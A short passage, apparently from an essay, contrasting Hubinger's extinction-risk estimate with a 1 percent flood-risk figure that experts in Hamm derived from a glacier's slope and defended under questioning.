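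Hubinger's estimate for extinction is at least ten times as high as the 1 percent that the experts in Hamm arrived at, and it covers a period a third as long. But those experts had visited the lake and the house, and both sides could question them about how they derived their figure from the slope of a glacier.
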